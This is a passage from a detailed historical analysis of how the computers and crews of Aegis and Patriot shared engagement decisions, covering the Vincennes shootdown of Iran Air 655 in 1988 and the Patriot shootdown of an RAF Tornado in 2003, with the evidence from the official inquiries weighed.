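# How the US military responded to mistaken shootdowns by Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

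## How Patriot and Aegis divide decisions between computer and crew

Patriot and Aegis are American air-defence systems that combine radar, computers and guided missiles so that a crew can find aircraft and missiles at long range and shoot them down. The Army moves Patriot by truck, and the Navy builds Aegis into warships. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both services kept their systems. It is hard to judge why, or whether the changes they made afterwards worked, without knowing which decisions the computer makes and which the crew makes.

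Patriot and Aegis have much the same layout. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, lists the main parts as radars, a command module that processes the radar data, launchers, and interceptors. In the Army's Patriot, these parts make up a fire unit, or battery, with a single radar that does work other systems of its class spread over nine. The battery's crew works in a control station. On an Aegis cruiser, the crew works in the combat information center, where sensor data come together and officers direct the weapons.

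### One engagement from detection to impact

In both systems, the computer handles detection. When the radar picks up an object, the computer opens a track, a numbered record of the object's position, speed and altitude, and updates it with each new radar return. Calfee (2003), in *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, gives a simplified, unclassified account of how a cruiser's team handles these tracks. The ship's SPY-1 radar can follow hundreds of aircraft while searching for new ones. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Vincennes detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, at an altitude of only 900 feet, and the system gave it a track number within seconds.

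People play some part even here. On an Aegis ship, a radar systems controller watches for jamming, faults and false returns. The team can also load a rule that deletes tracks that meet the rule's criteria for weather clutter before they crowd the screens.

The next step is classification, which means judging what kind of object a track is, and the two systems do it differently. Patriot's software classifies tracks itself, for example as ballistic missiles or as anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar emissions and so threaten the battery's own radar. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes the crew's role as applying outside information and context to the radar data. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's human-factors work on it after 2003. He is well placed to describe the system, but he also has a long-standing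 argument to make about it.

Aegis gave its crew no such label for aircraft types. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the 1988 investigation that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, which was "still a matter for human judgment". A receiver called the SLQ-32 helps the crew by picking up radar emissions from other aircraft and ships, and its computer lists the types that could have produced them. It gives only a bearing, so the operator has to estimate distance from the strength of the signal. Someone then enters the crew's conclusion into the system as a label, which stays with the track. An Aegis crew can therefore mislabel a track that the system has measured correctly, whereas on Patriot the wrong label can come from the software.

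Identification is the separate judgement of who an object belongs to. In both systems an operator can identify a track by hand from its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded radio signal, or the computer can do it automatically from much the same evidence. The computer does not have information from outside the track, such as intelligence reports, airline schedules or a conversation with the pilot. On a cruiser, an identification supervisor calls unknown aircraft by radio to query or warn them, and the officers in charge can send a fighter to look at them.

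The next step is deciding whether to fire. The computer ranks the threats and calculates an interception, and the crew applies the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may shoot. The operating mode determines whether the crew or the computer fires.

After launch, a Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight, and an Aegis operator can still halt an engagement, but neither has long to do it. The two missiles from the Vincennes reached the airliner 21 seconds after they left the ship. The crew also has no part in the final guidance of the PAC-3, the newest Patriot interceptor used in 2003. The missile flies towards where the system predicts the target will be, switches to its own seeker as it gets close, and steers to hit what the seeker finds there.

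### What an IFF reply can prove

The coded signal used in identification is called IFF, for identification friend or foe. A ship, battery or aircraft transmits an interrogation, and a transponder on the aircraft being identified answers automatically. Calfee lists five kinds of interrogation, or modes. Mode I gives a military aircraft's type or mission, and Mode II gives its individual number. Mode IV is encrypted and is used only to distinguish friendly forces from everyone else. Both civil and military aircraft answer Mode III, which air traffic controllers use to tell aircraft apart, and Mode C, which reports altitude.

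A correct reply is stronger evidence that an aircraft is friendly than silence is that it is hostile. Under the Army's manual for shoulder-fired missiles, *FM 44-46*, a correct Mode IV reply identifies an aircraft as a friend, a Mode III reply as a possible friend, and a wrong reply or none at all as unknown rather than enemy, since a friendly aircraft may have a faulty transponder or the wrong code.

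A civil reply also does not prove that an aircraft is civilian. Crowe pointed out that an attacker might reply in Mode III to disguise itself, or keep its transponder off, as Iranian F-4 fighters had done when they threatened American ships in April 1988. Replies can also come from the wrong aircraft. On the Vincennes, the operator of one IFF console had to manually set the distance from which it accepted replies, and that setting did not update as the selected track moved.

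Crews still have to decide how to respond to an unknown contact. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and advised directing as many air units as possible to any contact that did not reply. If time was short, the crew was to assume the contact was hostile.

### Who fires in each mode

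Kahn and colleagues compare the modes of the two systems using a 1987 Army manual, the 1991 Navy manual and Calfee's thesis, so their comparison fits the period of the shootdowns better than the systems in service now. In Aegis, "doctrine" means a set of conditions that the crew chooses in advance and loads into the computer.

| Task | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the track | Manual identification mode | Manual operation |
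| The computer identifies the track | Automatic identification mode | IFF doctrine sends interrogations within a chosen area; identification doctrine assigns friend, unknown or hostile |
| The computer proposes, a person fires | Semi-automatic mode | Auto SM |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | Auto-Special |

SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main anti-aircraft weapon. Under Auto SM, the computer picks out tracks that meet the crew's conditions and alerts the crew, which carries out the engagement manually. Calfee describes weapons doctrine that readies the missiles so that only a button press remains. Under Auto-Special, the computer carries out the engagement itself, and a person can only stop it. Both modes are meant to save seconds and prevent slips when a threat appears late or moves fast.

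Patriot has two engagement modes, semi-automatic and automatic. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise every launch, and Hawley rates this mode as only slightly more automated than Hawk, Patriot's predecessor. He regards automatic mode as fundamentally different because it is mostly all-or-none. It offers few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. An Aegis crew has finer control, at least in principle, because it writes the conditions under which each doctrine applies and can switch the identification doctrines on one at a time.

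The table also separates identifying a target from engaging it. This distinction matters more than the names of the modes, because a Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode may authorise a shot based on an identity that the computer assigned and no person checked.

Bode and Watts describe human control using a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from people deliberating about each target to programs that attack without any human involvement. Patriot's semi-automatic mode fits the third step, where the program selects a target and needs a person's approval to attack. Its automatic mode fits the fourth, where the person has only a veto and a limited time to use it. Bode and Watts argue that the two steps can merge in practice, because an operator with only seconds to decide cannot investigate the target, so approval becomes only a chance to object. They therefore count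 both steps as "on the loop", meaning that the person oversees a process that runs without them. Hawley, by contrast, calls semi-automatic Patriot an "in the loop" system, meaning that the person is a working part of the process.

Bode and Watts are right about what an operator can find out in a few seconds. But however little time the crew has, the mode still matters, because if the crew doesn't act, the system fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

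The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, held his fire when Flight 655 passed the 20-mile point where he had said he would engage. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05 Greenwich time, and the missiles that hit the aircraft left 17 seconds later. Neither Auto-Special nor any other automatic setting launched them. The crew gave the order because of what it believed at the time, so it is wrong to blame the shootdown on an autonomous weapon.

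### Where Patriot's automatic mode came from

A systems engineer at Patriot's prime contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. This account rests on one remark that Hawley reported decades later, and a design document would help confirm it, but it fits what the two systems have in common.

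Safeguard was meant to intercept a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to begin, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable because there would have been very little time and the tolerance for mistakes in a nuclear war was high. Airliners and returning fighters also don't fly that high, so there were few harmless things an object arriving on a ballistic path could be.

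Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly and civilian aircraft. The first version, which the Army fielded in January 1984, targeted aircraft, and crews were advised not to use automatic mode. Hawley took part in the development studies that led to this advice. By his account, the mode was kept because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

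Ballistic missiles left Patriot crews much less time to decide than aircraft did. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to stop them, and in the Gulf War of 1991 crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) defines a tactical ballistic missile as one that burns its rocket only at the start and then coasts along a ballistic path. Ignoring air drag and the curve of the earth, a missile fired for maximum distance R stays in the air for √(2R/g) seconds and comes down at a speed of √(gR), where g is the acceleration of gravity. For a range of 300 kilometres, that gives about four minutes of flight and an arrival speed of 1.7 kilometres a second, roughly ten times the speed at which Flight 655 was approaching the Vincennes. Drag slows a real missile towards the end, but when it is 50 kilometres away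 the crew still has only about half a minute.

Within that half minute, the crew or the computer has to classify the track, calculate an interception and launch, leaving the interceptor enough time to reach its target. When several missiles arrive together, there is less time for each. Hawley criticises the automatic mode but accepts that people working through such a raid track by track could be overwhelmed, and that the defence then needs a high level of automation. The Army drew the same conclusion, and its 2002 manual, cited by Kahn and colleagues, made automatic engagement Patriot's default.

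A battery set up for missiles still encounters aircraft. Hawley mentions batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could limit automatic fire to ballistic missiles. This limit protects aircraft only if the software classifies them correctly. If it mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, the system fires on it by itself.

Hawley calls the automation "brittle," meaning that it cannot deal reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations. If a rule labels every track whose speed and descent fall within certain bounds an anti-radiation missile, it can mislabel a friendly aircraft that happens to be descending fast in the wrong direction. Few objects are misclassified this way at the edge of space, but many can be over a battlefield. Hawley mentions reports from 1991, which he calls anecdotal, of near misses with friendly aircraft caused by classification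 and identification errors in automatic mode.

### What the crew has left to do

In automatic mode, the operator monitors an automated process and intervenes when it errs, rather than working each track. This is known as supervisory control, and Hawley argues that it is harder than doing the work by hand. The operator has to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happens, and needs a current picture of the surrounding situation to have any basis for deciding that the computer is wrong. Both abilities weaken with disuse. People who rarely handle a process themselves are slower to notice when it goes wrong, and even slower to take it over. Hawley concludes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

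Supervisors can also err by interfering too much. In a heavy missile raid, a crew that distrusts the software and insists on examining each engagement may keep it from stopping the raid. Crews need to match their trust to the situation, since they can have good reason to trust the software against a Scud and very little reason to trust the same software against a lone track in a busy air corridor.

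Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, in bad cases even against contrary evidence. They distinguish two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as when an operator authorises a shot at a track that the software has mislabelled. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because no alert prompted them to. The definition can be hard to apply. An operator who accepts a label with half a minute left and no contrary evidence at hand may have made the best choice available. To call that bias, one has to show that contrary evidence was within reach, or that better training would have led the operator to look for it.

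The opposite error is to neglect correct machine data, and the Vincennes is the standard example. The ship's recordings show Flight 655 climbing steadily in its assigned airway and answering in Mode III, but they contain no finding by the computer that it was an airliner. Crowe wrote that Aegis could not make that judgement. Kahn and colleagues are therefore right that the aircraft was climbing, but go too far in writing that Aegis identified it as civilian. According to the investigation, the four large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed. That figure appeared on smaller read-outs at the individual consoles, and he relied on his crew to report it. This is a more ordinary problem than the distrust of equipment that Kahn and colleagues suggest when they describe the case as a bias against the automation.

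## Iran Air 655: what Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The computers on the Vincennes recorded Flight 655's position, speed, altitude and IFF replies on magnetic tape from the moment the radar detected it. They also recorded many of the buttons the operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, could therefore compare what the crew remembered with the data available at their consoles.

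The tapes did not capture what the captain, his air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer did at their own consoles. Dotterway (1992), who interviewed Captain Rogers for her master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, points out that nobody recorded the voice circuits inside the ship either. What the crew told one another is known only from statements and testimony, most of it gathered over the next two weeks or so. Where the investigators could not determine the time of a remark, they estimated it.

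The Navy had an interest in what the tapes showed. The head of an Aegis program office led the team that analysed them and found that the airliner was climbing. Time reported in August 1988 that some people in Washington suspected the Navy of blaming the crew to protect the system. But operators on USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, also remembered the aircraft climbing to 10,000 or 11,000 feet.

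### From detection to firing

The crew of the Vincennes was already fighting when the airliner took off. Iranian Revolutionary Guard speedboats had fired towards the ship's helicopter that morning, and at 06:43 Greenwich time the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had also moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and warplanes.

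Rogers also knew what had happened to the captain of the frigate USS Stark, who waited too long when an Iraqi jet attacked his ship by mistake in May 1987. According to a 1988 opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson, 37 of the crew died and the Navy forced the captain to retire. Commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they could respond before being shot at.

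Rogers had rearranged his team for the Gulf. He put his most trusted air-defence officer beside him as adviser, and a less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying for the post, took over as anti-air warfare coordinator. The adviser also had to report to headquarters by radio about both the boats and the aircraft. He depended on two enlisted operators for most of what he knew about Flight 655: the identification supervisor, who worked an IFF console, and the tactical information coordinator, who passed track information over the internal circuit.

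The table sets the recorded data beside the crew's accounts. Distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Greenwich time | Recorded by the ship's computers | Reported or later recalled by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles; Mode III code 6760 | Mode III code 6675; some remembered hearing "F-14" or "possible F-4" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles; 6,160 feet; 334 knots; no Mode II reply | Mode II code 1100; "F-14" |
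| 06:51 | 29 miles; 7,000 feet; 350 knots | An inbound F-14; one officer suggested an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 miles; 10,000 feet; 360 knots | Several remembered a descent beginning |
| 06:53 | 16 to 14 miles; 11,230 feet rising to 12,000; 371 to 382 knots | 7,700 or 7,800 feet and 450 knots, though one operator remembered 11,000 feet |
| 06:54 | 10 miles at launch; 12,950 feet; 385 knots | About 7,800 feet; 445 knots; descending |

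When the track first appeared, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable at his console but did not match the track to Flight 655, because the flight was due to leave at 06:20 and was 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), who directed the Navy's history office when he wrote *The Fog of War*, adds that the darkness of the room and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai made the timetable harder to use.

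From 06:49 the ship sent warnings over the military and civilian distress frequencies. In these warnings, its operators correctly reported the aircraft climbing from 4,000 feet to 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000, while others in the room were coming to believe that a fighter was diving at them. The pilot never answered. Fogarty thought he was probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

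At 06:50 the identification supervisor announced an F-14, and in the same minute a shell jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. The internal voice circuit was so crowded that the crew had to switch between two channels. A minute later the adviser told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Another officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

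Rogers did not fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles because the ship had picked up no radar emissions to confirm it was a fighter. The lack of emissions did not rule out a fighter, since an F-14 can fly with its radar off. The Airbus carried a weather radar that the ship's SLQ-32 receiver should have been able to identify, but none of the three American ships nearby detected the radar's signal.

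Fogarty calculated that Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. Rogers spent much of that time on the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger, and his own display continued to show them. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region and endorsed the report, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide.

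### How another aircraft's IFF reply could have reached the airliner's track

The ship's main IFF equipment attaches replies to tracks automatically, and for Flight 655 it held only the civilian code, 6760. The identification supervisor was using the separate console whose distance setting, called the range gate, he had to move by hand. Fogarty reconstructed the error like this:

1. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, the supervisor selected its track and set the range gate over the airport.
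2. He kept the track selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the gate stayed where it was. At its recorded speed the airliner flew six or seven miles in that time.
3. The weather that morning trapped radio waves in a layer of air up to about 485 feet above the sea. This effect, called ducting, can carry signals well past the normal horizon, so the ship could exchange signals with an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.
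4. A military aircraft at the airport answered the ship's interrogation in Mode II with code 1100.
5. The reply appeared on the console while the airliner's track was still selected. The supervisor took it for the airliner's reply and, because intelligence had linked code 1100 with Iranian F-14s, announced an F-14. Another operator then put that label on the large screens in front of the captain.

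The tapes support the first two steps and the weather data support the ducting, but the rest is inference. Nobody established which aircraft replied, and Crist wrote only that a military aircraft on the ground was a plausible source. Fogarty listed a C-130 transport, an F-4 and an F-14 as candidates. A C-130 took off from Bandar Abbas at about the time the missiles were launched, answering in Mode I with code 11, which an operator might confuse with Mode II code 1100. But that was about four minutes after the F-14 announcement, so the C-130 can explain the error only if its transponder was already working on the ground.

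It is much more certain that the Mode II reply did not come from Flight 655. The main system never attached a Mode II reply to the flight's track, and the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment. When the tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft again after the announcement, he got only a Mode III reply.

Other operators remembered seeing code 1100, and some paired it with the same wrong civilian code, 6675. Fogarty attributed the wrong code to faulty memory. The code may also have spread by voice between operators, or the aircraft at the airport may have sent it along with code 1100, but the tapes don't show which happened.

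Some of the crew also remembered talk of a fighter at 06:47, about three minutes before the supervisor reported the Mode II reply. If they remembered the time correctly, people were expecting a fighter before any signal indicated one.

### Why several people reported a descent

The false altitude is harder to explain than the false IFF reply, because the correct figure was on the consoles. Between 44 miles and 10 miles from the ship, the airliner climbed about 300 feet per mile, but the tactical information coordinator reported it dropping by 1,000 feet per mile. He told investigators that he took "every open shot" on the circuit to make sure the officers had not forgotten the aircraft, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

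The adviser beside Rogers had the altitude on a read-out directly in front of him, but he passed on the reports without looking at it. He said afterwards that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt.

Fogarty asked the Navy's medical corps for help explaining this, and a psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously bends new information to fit. On this account, the coordinator was certain he was watching an F-14 attack, so he perceived the dive he expected. Drawing on their advice, Fogarty wrote that stress, fixation on one task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role".

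This explanation fits the coordinator's behaviour, but it would also fit almost any mistake that made the aircraft seem more dangerous. Fogarty also offered a simpler one, that the coordinator may have called out only the falling distance, which listeners took for altitude, or may have mixed up the two figures on his read-out. The recorded numbers make this quite believable. At 12 miles the airliner was at 12,370 feet, so its distance in miles nearly matched its altitude in thousands of feet. Someone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" on a crowded circuit could easily have thought the aircraft was descending.

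A mix-up of that kind doesn't explain why so many people remembered 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one operator's memory of that figure to the wreckage, which fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Others may have made the same mistake, in which case some of the evidence for a reported descent is a memory of the airliner falling after it was hit.

Dotterway found that the crew's memories disagreed with one another and with the tapes. She plotted 18 of them and measured the correlation between distance and altitude, which runs from −1 to +1. For the recorded flight it was −0.997, an almost perfectly straight climb as the aircraft came closer. For the memories it was +0.483, a weak trend toward descent.

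The effect of the altitude reports on the decision to fire is also uncertain. The airliner was 10 miles away at launch, 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key. At 385 knots it covered a mile in a little over nine seconds, so it was nearly 12 miles away when he turned it. The coordinator remembered no change in altitude between 15 miles and 11. If he was right, his reports of a descent came too late to affect the decision. But the investigation placed the first such report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and Rogers listed falling altitude among his reasons for firing.

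The officials who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the last report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that even taken together, the errors did not appear to change the picture decisively.

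Fogarty judged that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. That caution seems right, because Aegis would still have shown him an unidentified aircraft that had left a partly military airport, was heading for his ship and did not answer. The aircraft's speed really was rising, and the recorded figures fit both a climbing Airbus and an F-14 on patrol. But Rogers would not have been told that the aircraft was an F-14 or that it was diving, the two reports that most clearly suggested an attack.

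### What the displays left to the crew

To see an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select its track and find the figure on a small read-out that also listed its course, speed, distance, bearing and IFF codes. The read-out showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Rogers did not normally use his own read-out because he thought his operators could read theirs better. One of the large screens, which did not show live altitude, drew the airliner's 20-mile-wide route as a single line. An aircraft three miles from the line could therefore seem to have left the route, and the adviser told Rogers that this one had.

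Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the altitude problem to the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. Without that indicator, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and do the subtraction themselves during a battle.

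His managers had some good reasons to refuse. Display space was short, and more figures might have overloaded the operators. The radar's beam was also wide enough vertically to make the calculation unreliable. Radar calculates height from distance and the angle above the horizon, so at 20 miles an error of a tenth of a degree shifts the height by about 200 feet. Flight 655 was climbing about 30 feet a second, so an indicator that compared one second's reading with the next could have shown mostly noise, although averaging over a longer period would have reduced this.

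Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for such an indicator. Jaffe answered that RCA heard only from senior officers in the project office, who had not used these systems in operations. By his account, RCA wrote a specification, sent it to the Navy and then got a single meeting of a few hours. Ding interviewed Jaffe in 2023, decades after the argument, but the account is more credible because Jaffe also reported his managers' objections.

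Whether the indicator would have saved Flight 655 depends on what went wrong. An upward arrow beside the altitude figure would probably have corrected the coordinator if he lost track of earlier readings or confused altitude with distance, but it might not have if he had stopped taking in what was on his screen. An arrow on a small read-out would not have helped the adviser, who did not look at his. The strongest case is for showing the trend on the large screens, where Rogers and the officers around him could have seen it without selecting the track.

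Richard Pew, a psychologist, made a broader criticism when he testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association in September 1988. He said designers decide what to automate when they lay out a system's basic structure, and that they needed better ways to study operators' performance at that stage. His testimony supports Jaffe's view of how Aegis should have been designed, but it isn't evidence of what any operator saw on 3 July.

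Ding adds that Navy trials had given designers little chance to find such problems. He cites a General Accounting Office report based on interviews from before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced the answers. Its reviewers found that crews in trials could work out the general direction, timing and type of the test threats in advance. Because the crews knew a threat was coming, they got little practice at deciding whether an aircraft was a threat.

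### The track number that changed

Dotterway proposed another way the design could have misled the crew. American and allied ships shared their tracks over a data link, and each ship numbered its tracks from its own block of numbers. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis automatically matched the two reports to one aircraft, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators.

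The destroyer USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, then happened to give the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft. When the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the data link, it brought that track onto the link. Rogers told Dotterway that he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" as the airliner neared 20 miles. By his account, an operator typed the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and got the A-6. The answer was that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

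The tapes do contain a second 4474, which the operator of one fire-control console selected for five seconds at 06:52. It was 110 miles away, on a completely different bearing from the airliner, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, while the airliner's recorded speed was 360 to 385. The close match with the second 4474 is the best evidence for the idea, since scenario fulfillment doesn't explain why the crew would have settled on that particular speed.

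The rest is inference, and much of it depends on the account of Rogers, who had an obvious interest in an explanation that began with the computer. Fogarty's report contains no account from the operator of that console. The tapes do not show that the operator was answering the captain or that he told anyone what he saw. A single altitude reading cannot show a descent, so "descending" depends on Rogers's memory.

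The timing is also a problem for Dotterway's idea, because track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it. The track could have started the belief in a descent, but nobody could have kept reading the A-6's altitude from it during the final approach, when the coordinator was calling out his reports. Fogarty ruled out only a data-link mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, so his finding leaves Dotterway's idea open.

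Later writers differ in how confident they are about this idea. Cox states it as fact, writing that the report of a descent was true "but for the wrong aircraft". Ding calls it possible and argues that Aegis should at least have alerted operators when it changed a number. Roberts and Dotterway (1995) returned to the question of a second aircraft in *The Vincennes Incident* and conceded that some questions about the shootdown may never be fully answered. The switch of numbers and the second 4474 are well supported, and it is a reasonable guess that they caused the reports of a descent.

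### What the inquiry left out

Ding's main complaint is that the investigation was limited to the ship. That limit made it likely to find the causes among the crew. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the report and none to RCA. Fogarty did criticise the displays, but he did not ask who had designed them that way or why.

The report was also incomplete about the ship's location. Officials said in 1988 that the Vincennes had been in international waters. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the Pentagon had acknowledged the ship was in Iranian territorial waters for at least part of the incident. According to Cox, the Navy had removed this from the public version of Fogarty's report. Rogers had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders after his helicopter came under fire, and the admiral who gave him permission to shoot at the boats did not know he had crossed.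 Cox thinks the Iranians' short burst of fire was probably a warning.

The ship's movements are relevant to why the shootdown happened as well as to the law. Rogers had some control over the battle with the boats, the aircraft's course towards the ship and the shortage of time, although Crowe listed all three among the problems that Rogers could not control. Rogers had taken his ship towards the boats, and by 06:54 she was one mile from the centre of the airliner's route, so almost any flight to Dubai would have appeared to be coming straight at her. The pressure on the crew was partly a result of his decisions, although the helicopter gave him a reason to go north and a different course might have led to some other emergency.

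David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, blamed those decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes an article in which he said that the Vincennes had earned the nickname "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint "was not her long suit". David Evans, in a 1993 case study for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that Carlson saw the shootdown as the climax of aggressiveness that Rogers had first shown four weeks earlier.

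Fogarty recorded that Carlson considered the same aircraft no threat at the time, because of its path past his ship, the absence of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the record of earlier flights. Cox goes further and says Carlson thought it was an airliner. Carlson did not share his assessment with the Vincennes because he assumed Aegis gave its crew a better picture than he had. Two of his operators had identified a pilgrim flight to Mecca and remembered telling an officer, but the officer did not remember hearing it.

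Carlson's judgement shows that the available data could lead a trained officer to the right answer. But it was easier to make on the Sides, because the airliner was going to pass at a distance and the ship was not in a gunfight. Carlson's view of Rogers's temperament also comes from articles and interviews after the event, when he knew the outcome.

The two governments settled the compensation claim years later. EBSCO dates the payment to 1996, and The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, says the families of the Iranian victims received $61.8 million. The United States paid it *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting legal liability.

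## Patriot's mistaken engagements in 2003 and the restrictions that followed

The computers on the Vincennes measured the airliner's flight correctly, but the crew misjudged it. In 2003 the error began in Patriot's processing, and twice within two weeks its crews failed to catch it. After each shootdown, commanders restricted how Patriot could fire, and by Hawley's account the first restriction helped cause the second shootdown.

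Patriot's job in the invasion of Iraq was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that gives the US defence secretary independent advice. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The United States deployed up to 40 fire units, and four allies deployed another 22. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, so almost everything flying near a battery was friendly.

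Two headquarters shared control of the American batteries. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defences, while an operations centre in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, had tactical control of all air defence. The Air Force therefore had a say in when the Army's batteries could shoot, and it used that power in April.

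### The Tornado

Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet and killed both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, before either could start to eject. The missile hit at 23:48 Greenwich time on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so British documents and American newspapers give different dates.

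The RAF board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. It ran in parallel with the US Army's investigations and shared information with them. In the Ministry of Defence's summary, the events run like this:

1. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the radar picked up the Tornado.
2. The pilot began his descent towards the base. His flight path now met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at the battery.
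3. The crew sent an IFF interrogation and got no reply.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. It launched in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

Breaking Defense, a defence news site, wrote that Patriot batteries were firing automatically at the time. The Ministry of Defence does not specify the battery's mode, but says the crew launched the missile and could have waited. Both may be right. If the battery fired automatically only at ballistic missiles, a person would still have had to authorise the shot at the Tornado, which had been misidentified as an anti-radiation missile.

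### What the British inquiry found

The board named several contributory factors. The first was that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they were based on the many such missiles available around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria are a reasonable precaution when a battery doesn't know what it will face and few friendly aircraft are overhead, but in Kuwait coalition aircraft were landing day and night.

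Patriot's software counted the missing IFF reply among the signs of a hostile missile, and the board concluded that a Mode IV reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The crew then interrogated the track and again got no reply. This may have seemed like further evidence, but an aircraft with a broken transponder would fail the check every time, so repeating it couldn't distinguish the aircraft from a missile.

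It is less certain why the Tornado did not respond to IFF interrogation. Ground crew had tested its Mode IV equipment before engine start and found it working. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off, by accident or on purpose. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure that the cockpit warning might not show. The crew could have used the procedures for flying home with a failed IFF only if they had known about the failure, and the board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

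Every coalition aircraft used Mode I, an unencrypted code, as well as Mode IV, but nobody had loaded the Mode I codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes certainly raised the risk to aircraft in general, but it is doubtful that loading them would have saved the Tornado. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft would not have answered in Mode I either.

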